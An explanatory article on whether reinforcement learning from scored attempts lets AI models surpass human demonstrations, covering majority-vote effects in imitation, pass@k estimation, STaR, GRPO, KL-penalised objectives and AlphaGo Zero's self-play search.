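# Can learning from scored attempts take AI beyond human demonstrations?

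## What would it mean to go beyond human demonstrations?

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train a machine-learning model to do a task. In imitation learning, the model learns to reproduce records of people doing the task. In reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts are scored, and training makes attempts like those that scored well more likely. Many current systems use both methods. For example, a chatbot typically learns first from text people wrote and then from scores on its own answers.

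A student preparing for a mathematics exam can copy out worked solutions until she can produce similar ones unaided, or she can try the problems at the end of the chapter and see which of her answers get marks. Copying shows her every step of somebody's method. If she has only the marks to go on, she must find a method herself, but it can be one the textbook's author never considered. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made the same comparison in a social-media post. He described worked problems as demonstrations to imitate, and said practice problems usually come with the final answer but no solution.

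A student who only copies others seems unlikely to outdo them. A training guide from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, uses chess as an example and says that a model that learns from Magnus Carlsen's games can match him but not surpass him. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made the weaker claim that human data "may impose a ceiling" in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper that introduced the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Whether human data does impose one depends a good deal on what going beyond the demonstrations means.

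### Policies, demonstrations and graders

A model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to the actions it could take, such as AlphaGo Zero's possible moves in Go or a language model's possible responses to a question. A demonstration is a record of a person doing the task, and imitation adjusts the policy until the actions in such records become probable.

Learning from attempts requires an outcome score, which rates the final result and not the steps that led to it. Whatever gives the score is a grader. The simplest grader is an automated checker, a fixed program such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, an answer key or a suite of tests for computer code. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual checker for mathematics, which returns 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise,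 so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out still gets full marks.

People can also grade attempts. In an example from *Training Pipeline*, a set of Calvin University course slides, a model continues a question about the capital of France in four ways, including a multiple-choice list and a string of further questions. A person picks the plain sentence that names Paris. Since nobody can read millions of answers, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, on such choices. It can then score answers that no human has seen.

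Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the choice of grader limits what a model can learn from its attempts. If a person scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the model gets no credit for a good strategy that the person fails to recognize. They would rather score results, such as exam results for a language tutor, tensile strength for a new material, or even a diner's report that the cake was good. Their essay is a forecast by two leading reinforcement-learning researchers, not an experiment, but approving a plan does differ from observing its result.

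### Four meanings of "beyond"

The most modest claim is that a model does better than the average demonstrator. Researchers can test this by giving the model and the demonstrators the same tasks and comparing their mean scores.

Doing better than the best demonstrator is harder, and comparing average scores cannot show it. The model has to outscore the strongest individual, or win a match under agreed conditions. AlphaGo Zero had no demonstrators, so the comparison is with the best human players. It beat an earlier program, AlphaGo Lee, by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Lee had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in a 2016 match with the same time controls. This evidence is indirect, because AlphaGo Zero did not play Lee Sedol, but the margin leaves little doubt that it was the stronger player.

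A third claim is that the model has found a solution no person had found. Winning does not prove this, because a player can beat everybody by playing familiar moves with fewer blunders. Even a mediocre player can stumble on a good move that nobody has tried. Supporting the claim requires checking that the solution works and searching the human record for earlier examples. For AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues traced which *joseki*, or standard corner sequences, appeared during training. The program rediscovered several that professionals use and later favored variations that the researchers describe as previously unknown.

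The remaining claim compares the trained model only with the starting model, which is the same model before it trained on scored attempts. The claim is that the trained model solves a problem that the starting model cannot solve even with many attempts. A small model that learns long division in this way has gone beyond its starting point, even though people could have demonstrated the method.

People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. In work on language models, the evidence they misread is usually an average score. Yue and colleagues describe a widespread belief that training against automated checkers gives models new reasoning abilities. They object that an average can rise simply because a model succeeds more often on problems it could already solve. People can also mistake strength for originality. AlphaGo Zero predicted professional moves less accurately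 than a network of the same design trained on human games, yet it was beating that network within 24 hours of training. Its developers took this as a sign that it might be playing in a qualitatively different way. That is a reasonable guess, but the unknown corner sequences are better evidence of originality.

### How imitation can outdo the people it copies

Suppose three demonstrators answer a set of yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 44.1%. A majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, more often than any one of them. With eleven such demonstrators, the figure is about 92%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) traces the general result to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If voters are independent and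 equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, the majority's chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

In this setting, the majority vote is always right more often than the average demonstrator, but not always more often than the best one. If one demonstrator is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the average is still 70%. The majority is right 79.2% of the time, which is less often than the best demonstrator.

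A model that copies the demonstrators can give the majority's answer without anyone arranging a vote. If two of the three demonstrators answered "yes" to a question, a model that copies them faithfully gives "yes" a probability of two thirds. Its answer then depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how the model draws an answer from these probabilities. At temperature 1 it answers "yes" two times in three, and over all the questions it scores 70%, the same as the demonstrators' average. Near temperature 0 it nearly always gives the most probable answer, which is the majority's.

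Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *Transcendence* and tested it on chess. They say a model "transcends" when it outscores the best of its demonstrators. They show that if every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given answer, a model that copies them perfectly and samples at temperature 1 can never transcend, because its expected score is the mean of theirs. Lowering the temperature can allow the model to transcend.

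The researchers trained small language models on records of human chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game as text, with no board, no rules and no score for good play. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at three strengths. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

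The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players make different blunders at critical moments and the vote removes them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy player rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

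So imitation can beat the average demonstrator, and sometimes the best one. The example of Carlsen's games needs a qualification, because a model can also average away a single expert's mistakes if they are random. But none of this amounts to discovery. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

Besides voting, a model can surpass its sources by combining what different experts know. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world, so that they knew exactly which facts each expert had right. In one experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts. With enough experts, each writing mostly about what they knew, the model still became almost perfectly accurate, having in effect learned to rely on each expert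 in their own area. Another experiment asked for conclusions that required two facts when no single expert knew both. The model got 34% of these right, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and over 60% when it could write out the intermediate step. Imitation can therefore yield an answer that none of its sources could have given, at least where the parts are already in the data. The framework does not cover what Abreu and colleagues call "skill discovery".

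### Why shared errors do not cancel

All the arithmetic of voting assumes that voters make mistakes independently. But people who have never met can still make related mistakes, because they read the same textbooks, reason with the same concepts and see the same misleading evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that voters who cannot influence one another make unrelated mistakes, since a common cause can push them all the same way.

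Suppose the demonstrators are again right 70% of the time, but a fifth of the questions involve a popular misconception. Each demonstrator is right only 10% of the time on those questions and 85% of the time on the rest. A vote of three is then right on 75.7% of questions instead of 78.4%. More voters help on the ordinary questions but make the wrong answer more likely to win on the others, so no number of voters can raise accuracy above 80%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a group grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which shared circumstances leave each member more likely to be wrong than right. The vote can do worse than its average member, although the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that its error rate is never more than twice the members' average.

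Recent papers have measured how much shared errors weaken a vote, though among language models rather than human demonstrators. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on estimation problems, which makes thirty answers worth about 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of that correlation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

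Silver and Sutton give a historical example. A model that learned from the experts of a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms. Polling more of those experts would not have led it to Newtonian mechanics, because their shared assumption had to be tested against the world. A score that doesn't depend on the demonstrators' opinions makes such a test possible.

### Pass@k

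At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the Colombian questions. Nobody could have achieved that score without using an answer key to choose among the models' answers, but it shows how many of the questions were within the group's reach. Researchers also ask how many questions are within a single model's reach when they want to know whether training took it beyond what it could do before.

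The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a pass@100 of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt from 1% to 63%, that is a very large improvement in practice, but the starting model already had about the same chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts.

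In practice nobody knows p. The obvious remedy is to measure the success rate and put it into the formula, but Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives too low a figure on average. They proposed an estimator that avoids the bias. Sample n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

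where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k attempts drawn from the n, without putting any back, all turn out to be failures. With 2 successes in 200 attempts, a draw of 100 misses both with probability (100/200) × (99/199), or about 25%, so the estimate of pass@100 is 75%. With one success it would be 50%, and with none it would be 0. Single estimates jump about, but for a model whose true rate is 1% they average out at the correct 63%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out the conditions: the attempts must be independent draws from the model, and n should be reasonably large relative to k.

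Pass@100 has to be calculated separately for each problem. A model that averages 1% over a hundred problems may have a 1% chance of solving each one on any try, which gives a pass@100 of 63%. Or it may solve one problem every time and the other 99 never, which gives a pass@100 of 1%.

A claim that a model "cannot solve" a problem also needs to specify the number of attempts. A thousand failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of around 0.3%, and Yue and colleagues note that even random typing would eventually produce any solution, given an astronomical number of tries. They treat 128 or 1,024 attempts as realistic, and they read some of the mathematical working by hand because a model with many tries can reach the right final answer by luck. Researchers still dispute how well pass@k measures ability, but it at least makes the right comparison, between the trained model and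 what the base model can solve in many attempts.

AlphaGo Zero started from a network that played at random, so almost any competent play went beyond it. A language model starts from a vast amount of human writing. Abreu and colleagues point out that such a model learns to mimic a group of people rather than any one person, so it can discuss cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well before any of its attempts are scored. Covering more subjects than any individual is therefore unremarkable for a language model, and anyone who claims it has beaten the best demonstrator has to name the field. A system can also start from a lot of human work even when it learns mostly from scored attempts. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that Silver and Sutton offer as an early success of learning from experience, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had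 written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more.

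## How do scored attempts make a model better?

Training on scored attempts works in rounds. After each batch of attempts is scored, training changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the better attempts more probable. The changed model then makes the next batch. In one round of mathematics training, the model might write 16 solutions to each of a thousand problems, which are scored by comparing their final answers with an answer key.

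A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so training makes a solution more probable by raising those token probabilities. Imitation raises the probability of a human demonstration in the same way. Learning from scored attempts differs from imitation in where the text comes from and in how much training raises or lowers the probability of each text.

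### Retraining on successes

The simplest version of the loop discards the failures and imitates the successes. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) describes an early related method, called expert iteration, for Hex, a board game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. The "apprentice" was a neural network that chose moves quickly, and the "expert" was a slower program that searched ahead through possible continuations. The network learned only by imitating the moves that the search picked, but each improved network guided a better search, which gave the network stronger moves to imitate in the next round. The final program learned without human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

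Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to written reasoning in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples so that it would write out its steps before answering. They kept the solutions whose final answers matched the answer key, retrained the original model on them, and used the retrained model to produce the next batch. GPT-J started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit addition and close to zero on longer sums. After 16 rounds, it answered 89.5% of sums of up to five digits correctly, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, it nearly matched a model 30 times its size.

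This loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because a problem with no correct solution adds nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for a solution that led to it, and training on that solution with the hint removed. Accuracy on addition rose especially quickly with these hints, so unaided attempts don't explain all of the gain. However, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports that in preliminary experiments, hints led to many more solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. *EpiCaR* (2026), which still uses STaR as its main point of comparison, reports that STaR often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

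Singh and colleagues left out the hints in their method, ReST-EM, and used larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family. They drew 32 attempts at each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems and kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. The largest model solved 41% of test problems on one try after two rounds, and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many attempts per problem reached 40.3%. Attempts from the improved model therefore seem to help more than extra attempts from the original, although the gap is small and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the noise.

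Training worked less well for programming, which had only 2,342 training problems. Most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round lowered test results even though results on the training problems kept improving. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning the model was learning the particular problems rather than how to program.

### The policy gradient

Filtering takes many training steps on one fixed batch of solutions and makes no direct use of failed attempts. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025), a tutorial on the standard algorithms, lists both among filtering's shortcomings. The natural fix is to update the model after each small batch and weight every attempt by its score.

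The mathematics behind this is short. Write π(y) for the probability that the model gives to response y, and r(y) for the score of that response. The model's average score is

J = Σ π(y) × r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Training needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. The scores don't depend on the parameters, so only π(y) changes. Because ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y),

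∇J = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over responses that the model itself produces, so we can estimate it from a sample when there are too many possible responses to add up. We multiply each sampled attempt's score by the direction that would make that attempt more probable, then average the results. This estimate is the policy gradient. It requires only the score, not knowledge of how the grader arrived at it, so a test suite or a person can serve as the grader.

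If a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the wrong attempts add nothing to the average, so a single step has the same effect as a single step of imitating the correct attempts. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out this connection and described STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient.

Failed attempts start to influence training once a baseline, such as the average score, is subtracted from every score. Subtracting the same number b everywhere leaves the true gradient unchanged, because the extra term is b × Σ π(y) × ∇log π(y), which equals b × ∇Σ π(y), and this is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. But it makes estimates from a few samples much less noisy. Suppose all scores lie between 100 and 101. Without a baseline, each update strongly favors whichever attempts were sampled, and the small differences between their scores become clear only after a great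 many samples. With the average as the baseline, above-average attempts become more probable and below-average ones less. The score minus the baseline is called the attempt's advantage.

The attempts should also come from the current model, because the formula averages over that model's responses and attempts from an older version give a different average. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) discusses the classical correction, which takes the ratio of each token's probability under the current model to its probability under the older one, and multiplies these ratios together. The variance of that product typically grows exponentially with the length of the response, so the correction is impractical for long solutions.

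### Comparing attempts at the same problem

A good baseline should depend on the problem, since one success in ten is poor on an easy problem and impressive on a hard one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network is usually about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It makes a group of attempts at the same problem and compares them with one another:

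advantage of attempt i = (score of i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes every token in the two correct solutions more probable and every token in the six wrong ones less probable. With one success in eight, the advantages would be +2.65 and −0.38, and with seven successes they would be +0.38 and −2.65. An attempt with the rarer outcome always affects the update more, so a lucky success on a hard problem has a large effect, as does a careless failure on an easy one.

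Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If six attempts scored 0.50 and two scored 0.51, the advantages would again be −0.58 and +1.73. The lost scale doesn't matter when attempts only pass or fail, but with a learned grader, a trivial difference in scores can have as much influence as the difference between right and wrong.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on how far one batch can move the model. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, and let A be the attempt's advantage. The token contributes the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ) × A to the objective, where clip keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a correct solution stops contributing to that batch's updates once its probability has risen by 20%. The limit matters only when training makes several updates from the same attempts. *DeepSeekMath*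 made only one, so ρ was still 1 and the limit had no effect.

In that experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model made 64 attempts at each of about 144,000 questions, and a learned grader scored them. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. Many later projects, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), replaced the learned grader with an automated checker. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more attempts per problem than its predecessors, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on how the others in its group did.

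### When every attempt fails

If every attempt in a group is wrong, every score is 0, the mean is 0, and each score minus the mean is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is exactly 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the scores from that problem then contribute nothing to the update, so the model learns nothing from it.

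This happens often on hard problems. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 16 attempts in a group fail with probability 0.99^16, or about 85%. At a 0.1% chance, that rises to 98%. Raising the group size to 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, lowers the 85% to 53% but takes four times the compute. A group in which every attempt succeeds is just as uninformative, but then the model has little left to learn from that problem. If the success rate is one half, all 16 attempts have the same result in only about one in 33,000 groups.

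A different baseline would not help much. If PPO's second network had predicted a few successes, the 16 failures would count as worse than expected and become less probable. But there are countless ways to get a problem wrong, and making 16 of them less likely does little to show what would be right. STaR stalls for much the same reason.

Developers therefore have to choose problems of suitable difficulty and update the selection as the model improves. Cai and colleagues let the model try each problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. When too many problems were still unsolved after 256 attempts, they mixed in easier ones so that some groups would contain both successes and failures. They measured and sorted the problems again after each round of training.

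### Staying close to the starting model

A change that helps on the training problems can make the model worse at everything else. Patel describes this danger and a second one, in which a learned grader has never seen incoherent text and gives high scores to well-formatted nonsense. A common safeguard is to charge the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the starting model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler:

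KL = Σ new(y) × log( new(y) / old(y) )

Here old(y) and new(y) are the probabilities of response y before and after training, and the logarithm is natural. The formula averages, over responses from the new model, the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. The result is 0 if nothing has changed, and infinite if the new model can produce a response that the old one could not.

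Training then maximizes the average score minus β × KL, where β sets the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this rule has an exact formula. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the total, so r(y) − β × log(new(y) / old(y)) must have the same value for every response. Rearranging this gives

new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

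where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the score.

Suppose β is 0.2, a correct response scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the starting model succeeds 1% of the time. The probability of each correct response is multiplied by exp(5), about 148, and that of each wrong one by 1. Correct responses then have a total weight of 0.01 × 148 = 1.48, against 0.99 for wrong ones, so the new success rate is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.99), or about 60%. After the penalty, the value at 60% is 0.18, compared with 0.01 for staying at 1% and 1 − 0.2 × log(100), or 0.08, for moving to 100%.

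The formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the proportions among them don't change. If the starting model's rare successes used one method nine times as often as another, the optimal policy's successes do too. A response with probability zero stays at zero, whatever its score or the penalty for departing from the starting model. On this account, training redistributes probability among responses the starting model could already produce.

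The result depends heavily on β. If β is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the same 1% chance of success rises to only 7%. If β is 0.05, even a one-in-a-million success becomes 99.8% probable at the optimum. But the formula describes where training would end up if it could take every possible response into account. A model that makes 16 attempts at a time would need 62,500 groups, on average, to produce a single one-in-a-million success. A solution can therefore be too unlikely for training to find even when its probability is not zero.

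The weight given to the penalty varies. *DeepSeekMath* set its coefficient at 0.04, although its objective differs enough from the one above that the percentages don't carry over. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) presents a version of GRPO in which β may be zero, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* leaves the penalty out. Omitting it makes some sense with an automated checker, which is less likely to accept well-formatted nonsense. Without the penalty, however, nothing in the objective favors variety, since a model that solves a problem the same way every time scores as well as one that can solve it ten ways.

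### Why the formula doesn't settle what a network can learn

A neural network uses the same parameters to answer every problem, so training can't set the probability of each response to each problem separately, although the formula assumes it can. Networks are normally used because what they learn on one problem can improve their answers to others. In expert iteration, the search finds good moves in particular positions, and the network generalizes them to positions the search never examined. Similarly, a language model that learns to carry a digit in two-digit sums may get better at three-digit sums, even if all its attempts at those had failed.

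Suppose a problem requires two techniques, and the starting model uses each one in only 1 of every 1,000 attempts that need it. If the two are independent, the model solves the problem once in a million attempts, so a group of 16 attempts will almost never contain a success. If the training set also has easier problems that need only one of the techniques, about 1.6% of the groups on those problems will contain a success, which is enough to learn from if there are many such problems. If training raises the model's rate of using each technique to 50%, it will solve the hard problem in one of four attempts, even if no attempt at that problem earned a point during training.

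The other gap in the argument is that it leaves out repeated rounds of training. *DeepSeekMath* reset its reference model to the current model at the start of each iteration, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the original. With β at 0.2, a round that reached the optimum would multiply the odds of success by 148. A one-in-a-million chance of success would rise to about 1 in 6,700 after one round, 2% after two and 77% after three, provided that training could find a successful attempt to learn from.

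A language model gives every possible text a probability above zero, but the sampling procedure can reduce some of those probabilities to zero. Singh and colleagues drew each token from the 40 most probable candidates, so a solution that depended on the 41st could not appear. If training on one problem had no effect on the others, that solution's probability would stay at zero through any number of rounds. But training on other problems could move the token into the top 40, and the solution could then appear in a later round.

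This shows only that training could let a model find new solutions. Cai and colleagues point out that shared parameters can also do damage, because a model that concentrates on its most reliable methods may lose rare solutions it used to find. We need experiments on problems that the starting model cannot solve to determine which effect is stronger.

### What a score leaves out and what attempts add

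A pass/fail score contains at most one bit of information on average, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, because failure is so predictable. A demonstration provides information at every token. If a written solution is 500 tokens long and the model would have given each token a probability of one half, the solution contains 500 bits that the model could not have predicted, as much as the scores of more than 6,000 attempts at a 1% success rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of demonstrations, since many of those bits concern wording and have nothing to do with whether the solution works.

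A single score also doesn't show where an attempt went wrong. GRPO with outcome scores gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a solution is sound until an arithmetic slip in its last line, the sound steps become less probable along with the slip. Sound steps turn up more often in successes than in failures, so training tends to correct this, but only over many attempts. In tests on a smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* got better results by scoring each step, which requires a grader that can judge steps rather than just an answer key.

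Attempts have the advantage of coming from the model's own distribution. A model trained only on correct solutions gets no examples of how to recover from a mistake, and it will eventually make one. In the Hex experiments, Anthony and colleagues first trained the network on 100,000 positions from the search program's own games. They then added three batches of 100,000 positions that the network itself had reached, with each position paired with the search program's choice of move. The network gained 120 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two in three games against its earlier self. Any additional data would probably have produced some of that gain.

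*Beyond Human Data* compares model-written solutions with human demonstrations more directly. Singh and colleagues took about 5,000 mathematics questions and trained one copy of the model on a human solution to each, and another copy on a single correct solution that the model had written itself. The model learned more from its own solutions. The researchers suggest that these were closer to what it would naturally write, but that doesn't fully explain why a smaller PaLM 2 model also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human ones. Perhaps the two models write alike, or perhaps the human solutions skipped steps that a model needs.

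There is better evidence that attempts should come from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* compared two forms of filtering on its 1.3-billion-parameter model, one that used the starting model's successes throughout and one that kept drawing new attempts as training went on. The two were about equal early in training, when the models were still nearly identical, but the version with new attempts did clearly better later.

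Learning from its own mistakes also seems to help a model, though this is harder to establish. GRPO makes failed attempts less likely, while filtering ignores them, and GRPO did better than filtering with new attempts in the same set of tests. But GRPO also weighted each attempt by a learned grader's score, while filtering treated all correct answers alike, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. Cao and colleagues suggest that failures sampled from a different policy are not particularly worth learning from, and the model in training might never have made those mistakes.

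## Why did it surpass human play in games?

Game programs learned from their own attempts long before language models did. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon trained a neural network on backgammon games it played against itself. The network estimated each side's chance of winning from each position. After every move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. This procedure, called temporal-difference learning, brought TD-Gammon to master level.

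People still contributed by designing features that described each position to the network. Silver and colleagues reviewed self-taught programs for chess, checkers, Othello and other games and found human help in all of them, such as hand-set piece values or existing programs used as training opponents. In Go, programs that learned by temporal differences had reached only a weak amateur level.

DeepMind first trained its Go program, AlphaGo, on human games. One network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved by policy-gradient training in games against itself. A second network learned to predict who would win those games, and a search program used both networks. This version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and its successor, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero did not use the human games that earlier versions had started with (DeepMind,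 2017). Later in 2017, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Within 24 hours of training, it was beating Stockfish and Elmo, leading programs for chess and shogi, and it won 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

### How search improves a policy

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program doesn't simply play the most probable move. It first runs 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds in training. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

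Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network gave it, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network favors and the search has neglected. It shrinks as a move gets more simulations.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 80% and move B 20%. After 100 simulations, 90 have tried A, with an average winning chance of 0.45, and 10 have tried B, with an average of 0.60. If c is 1, A's total is 0.45 + 0.8 × 10/91, or 0.54, and B's is 0.60 + 0.2 × 10/11, or 0.78, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages hold, B will have about 87% of the simulations after 1,600. The program chooses its move according to these shares, so it will probably play B, which the network alone would have played 20% of the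 time.

This works because positions often become easier to judge a few moves later. The network may overrate a group of stones that is about to be captured, but a simulation that plays out the capture reaches a board where those stones are gone. Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator because its move probabilities usually select much stronger moves than the network's own.

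Training then teaches the network to produce the improved probabilities without searching. After each game, the program knows the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every position in the game, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a)

where v is the network's prediction of the result, p(a) is the probability it gave to move a, and π(a) is the share of simulations that went to a. (A further small term keeps the parameters from growing too large.) The first part improves the prediction of the winner. The second part makes the network imitate the search, as in expert iteration. In the example, training would push the network's probability for B from 20% towards 87%.

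The search thus provides a separate target for each move, which the outcome score alone does not. A player who loses a game through one blunder still gets a useful target for every position before it. To reduce the risk that improbable moves would never be tried, AlphaGo Zero also mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The noise gave every legal move some chance of being tried, and the search could still reject the bad ones.

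Much of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength came from search during play. The final version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games. By the same formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though the formula is unreliable for gaps this large.

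### What human games added

Silver and colleagues trained a network on human games from KGS, an online server, and had it play with the same kind of search as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day, although the human-trained network predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games and AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero also outperformed AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0, using 4 of Google's specialized chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

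The self-taught network also seems to have predicted the winner more accurately. According to the paper's text, the human-trained network was better at this, but the paper's own table gives it a higher mean squared error (0.207) than the self-taught one (0.177). Part of the difference may come from the training, since the researchers gave predictions of the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight when they trained on human games, to prevent overfitting.

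AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a different order from people. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its games showed a grasp of influence and territory. Ladders, which are long zigzag capturing sequences, are among the first things people learn, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later.

This experiment doesn't show that human games hold a program back. The KGS games were by amateurs, and the human-trained network had no self-play afterwards. AlphaGo Master is a better test, because it used AlphaGo Zero's learning algorithm and network design but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master 89–11. But Master also used hand-designed features and an older way of evaluating positions, so its human start may not explain the loss.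 Both programs went far beyond human play, so continued learning from scored games seems to have mattered much more than whether training began with human games.

### What made Go suitable

A program can compute an exact score in Go with very little computation, although someone has to choose the rules. Human scoring conventions become ambiguous if play stops before the players have settled their borders. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which suit computers, and played its matches under Chinese rules. An exact final score can also come too late to guide learning. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that the researchers behind a program for the team video game Dota 2 relied on intermediate rewards that experts had carefully designed.

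The rules of Go also provide a perfect simulator, so a search can compute exactly which position follows a move. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) instead searched using a model of the game that it had learned from play. It still needed a fast copy of the real game to play in, and learning a model of a factory or a patient by trial and error would be much harder.

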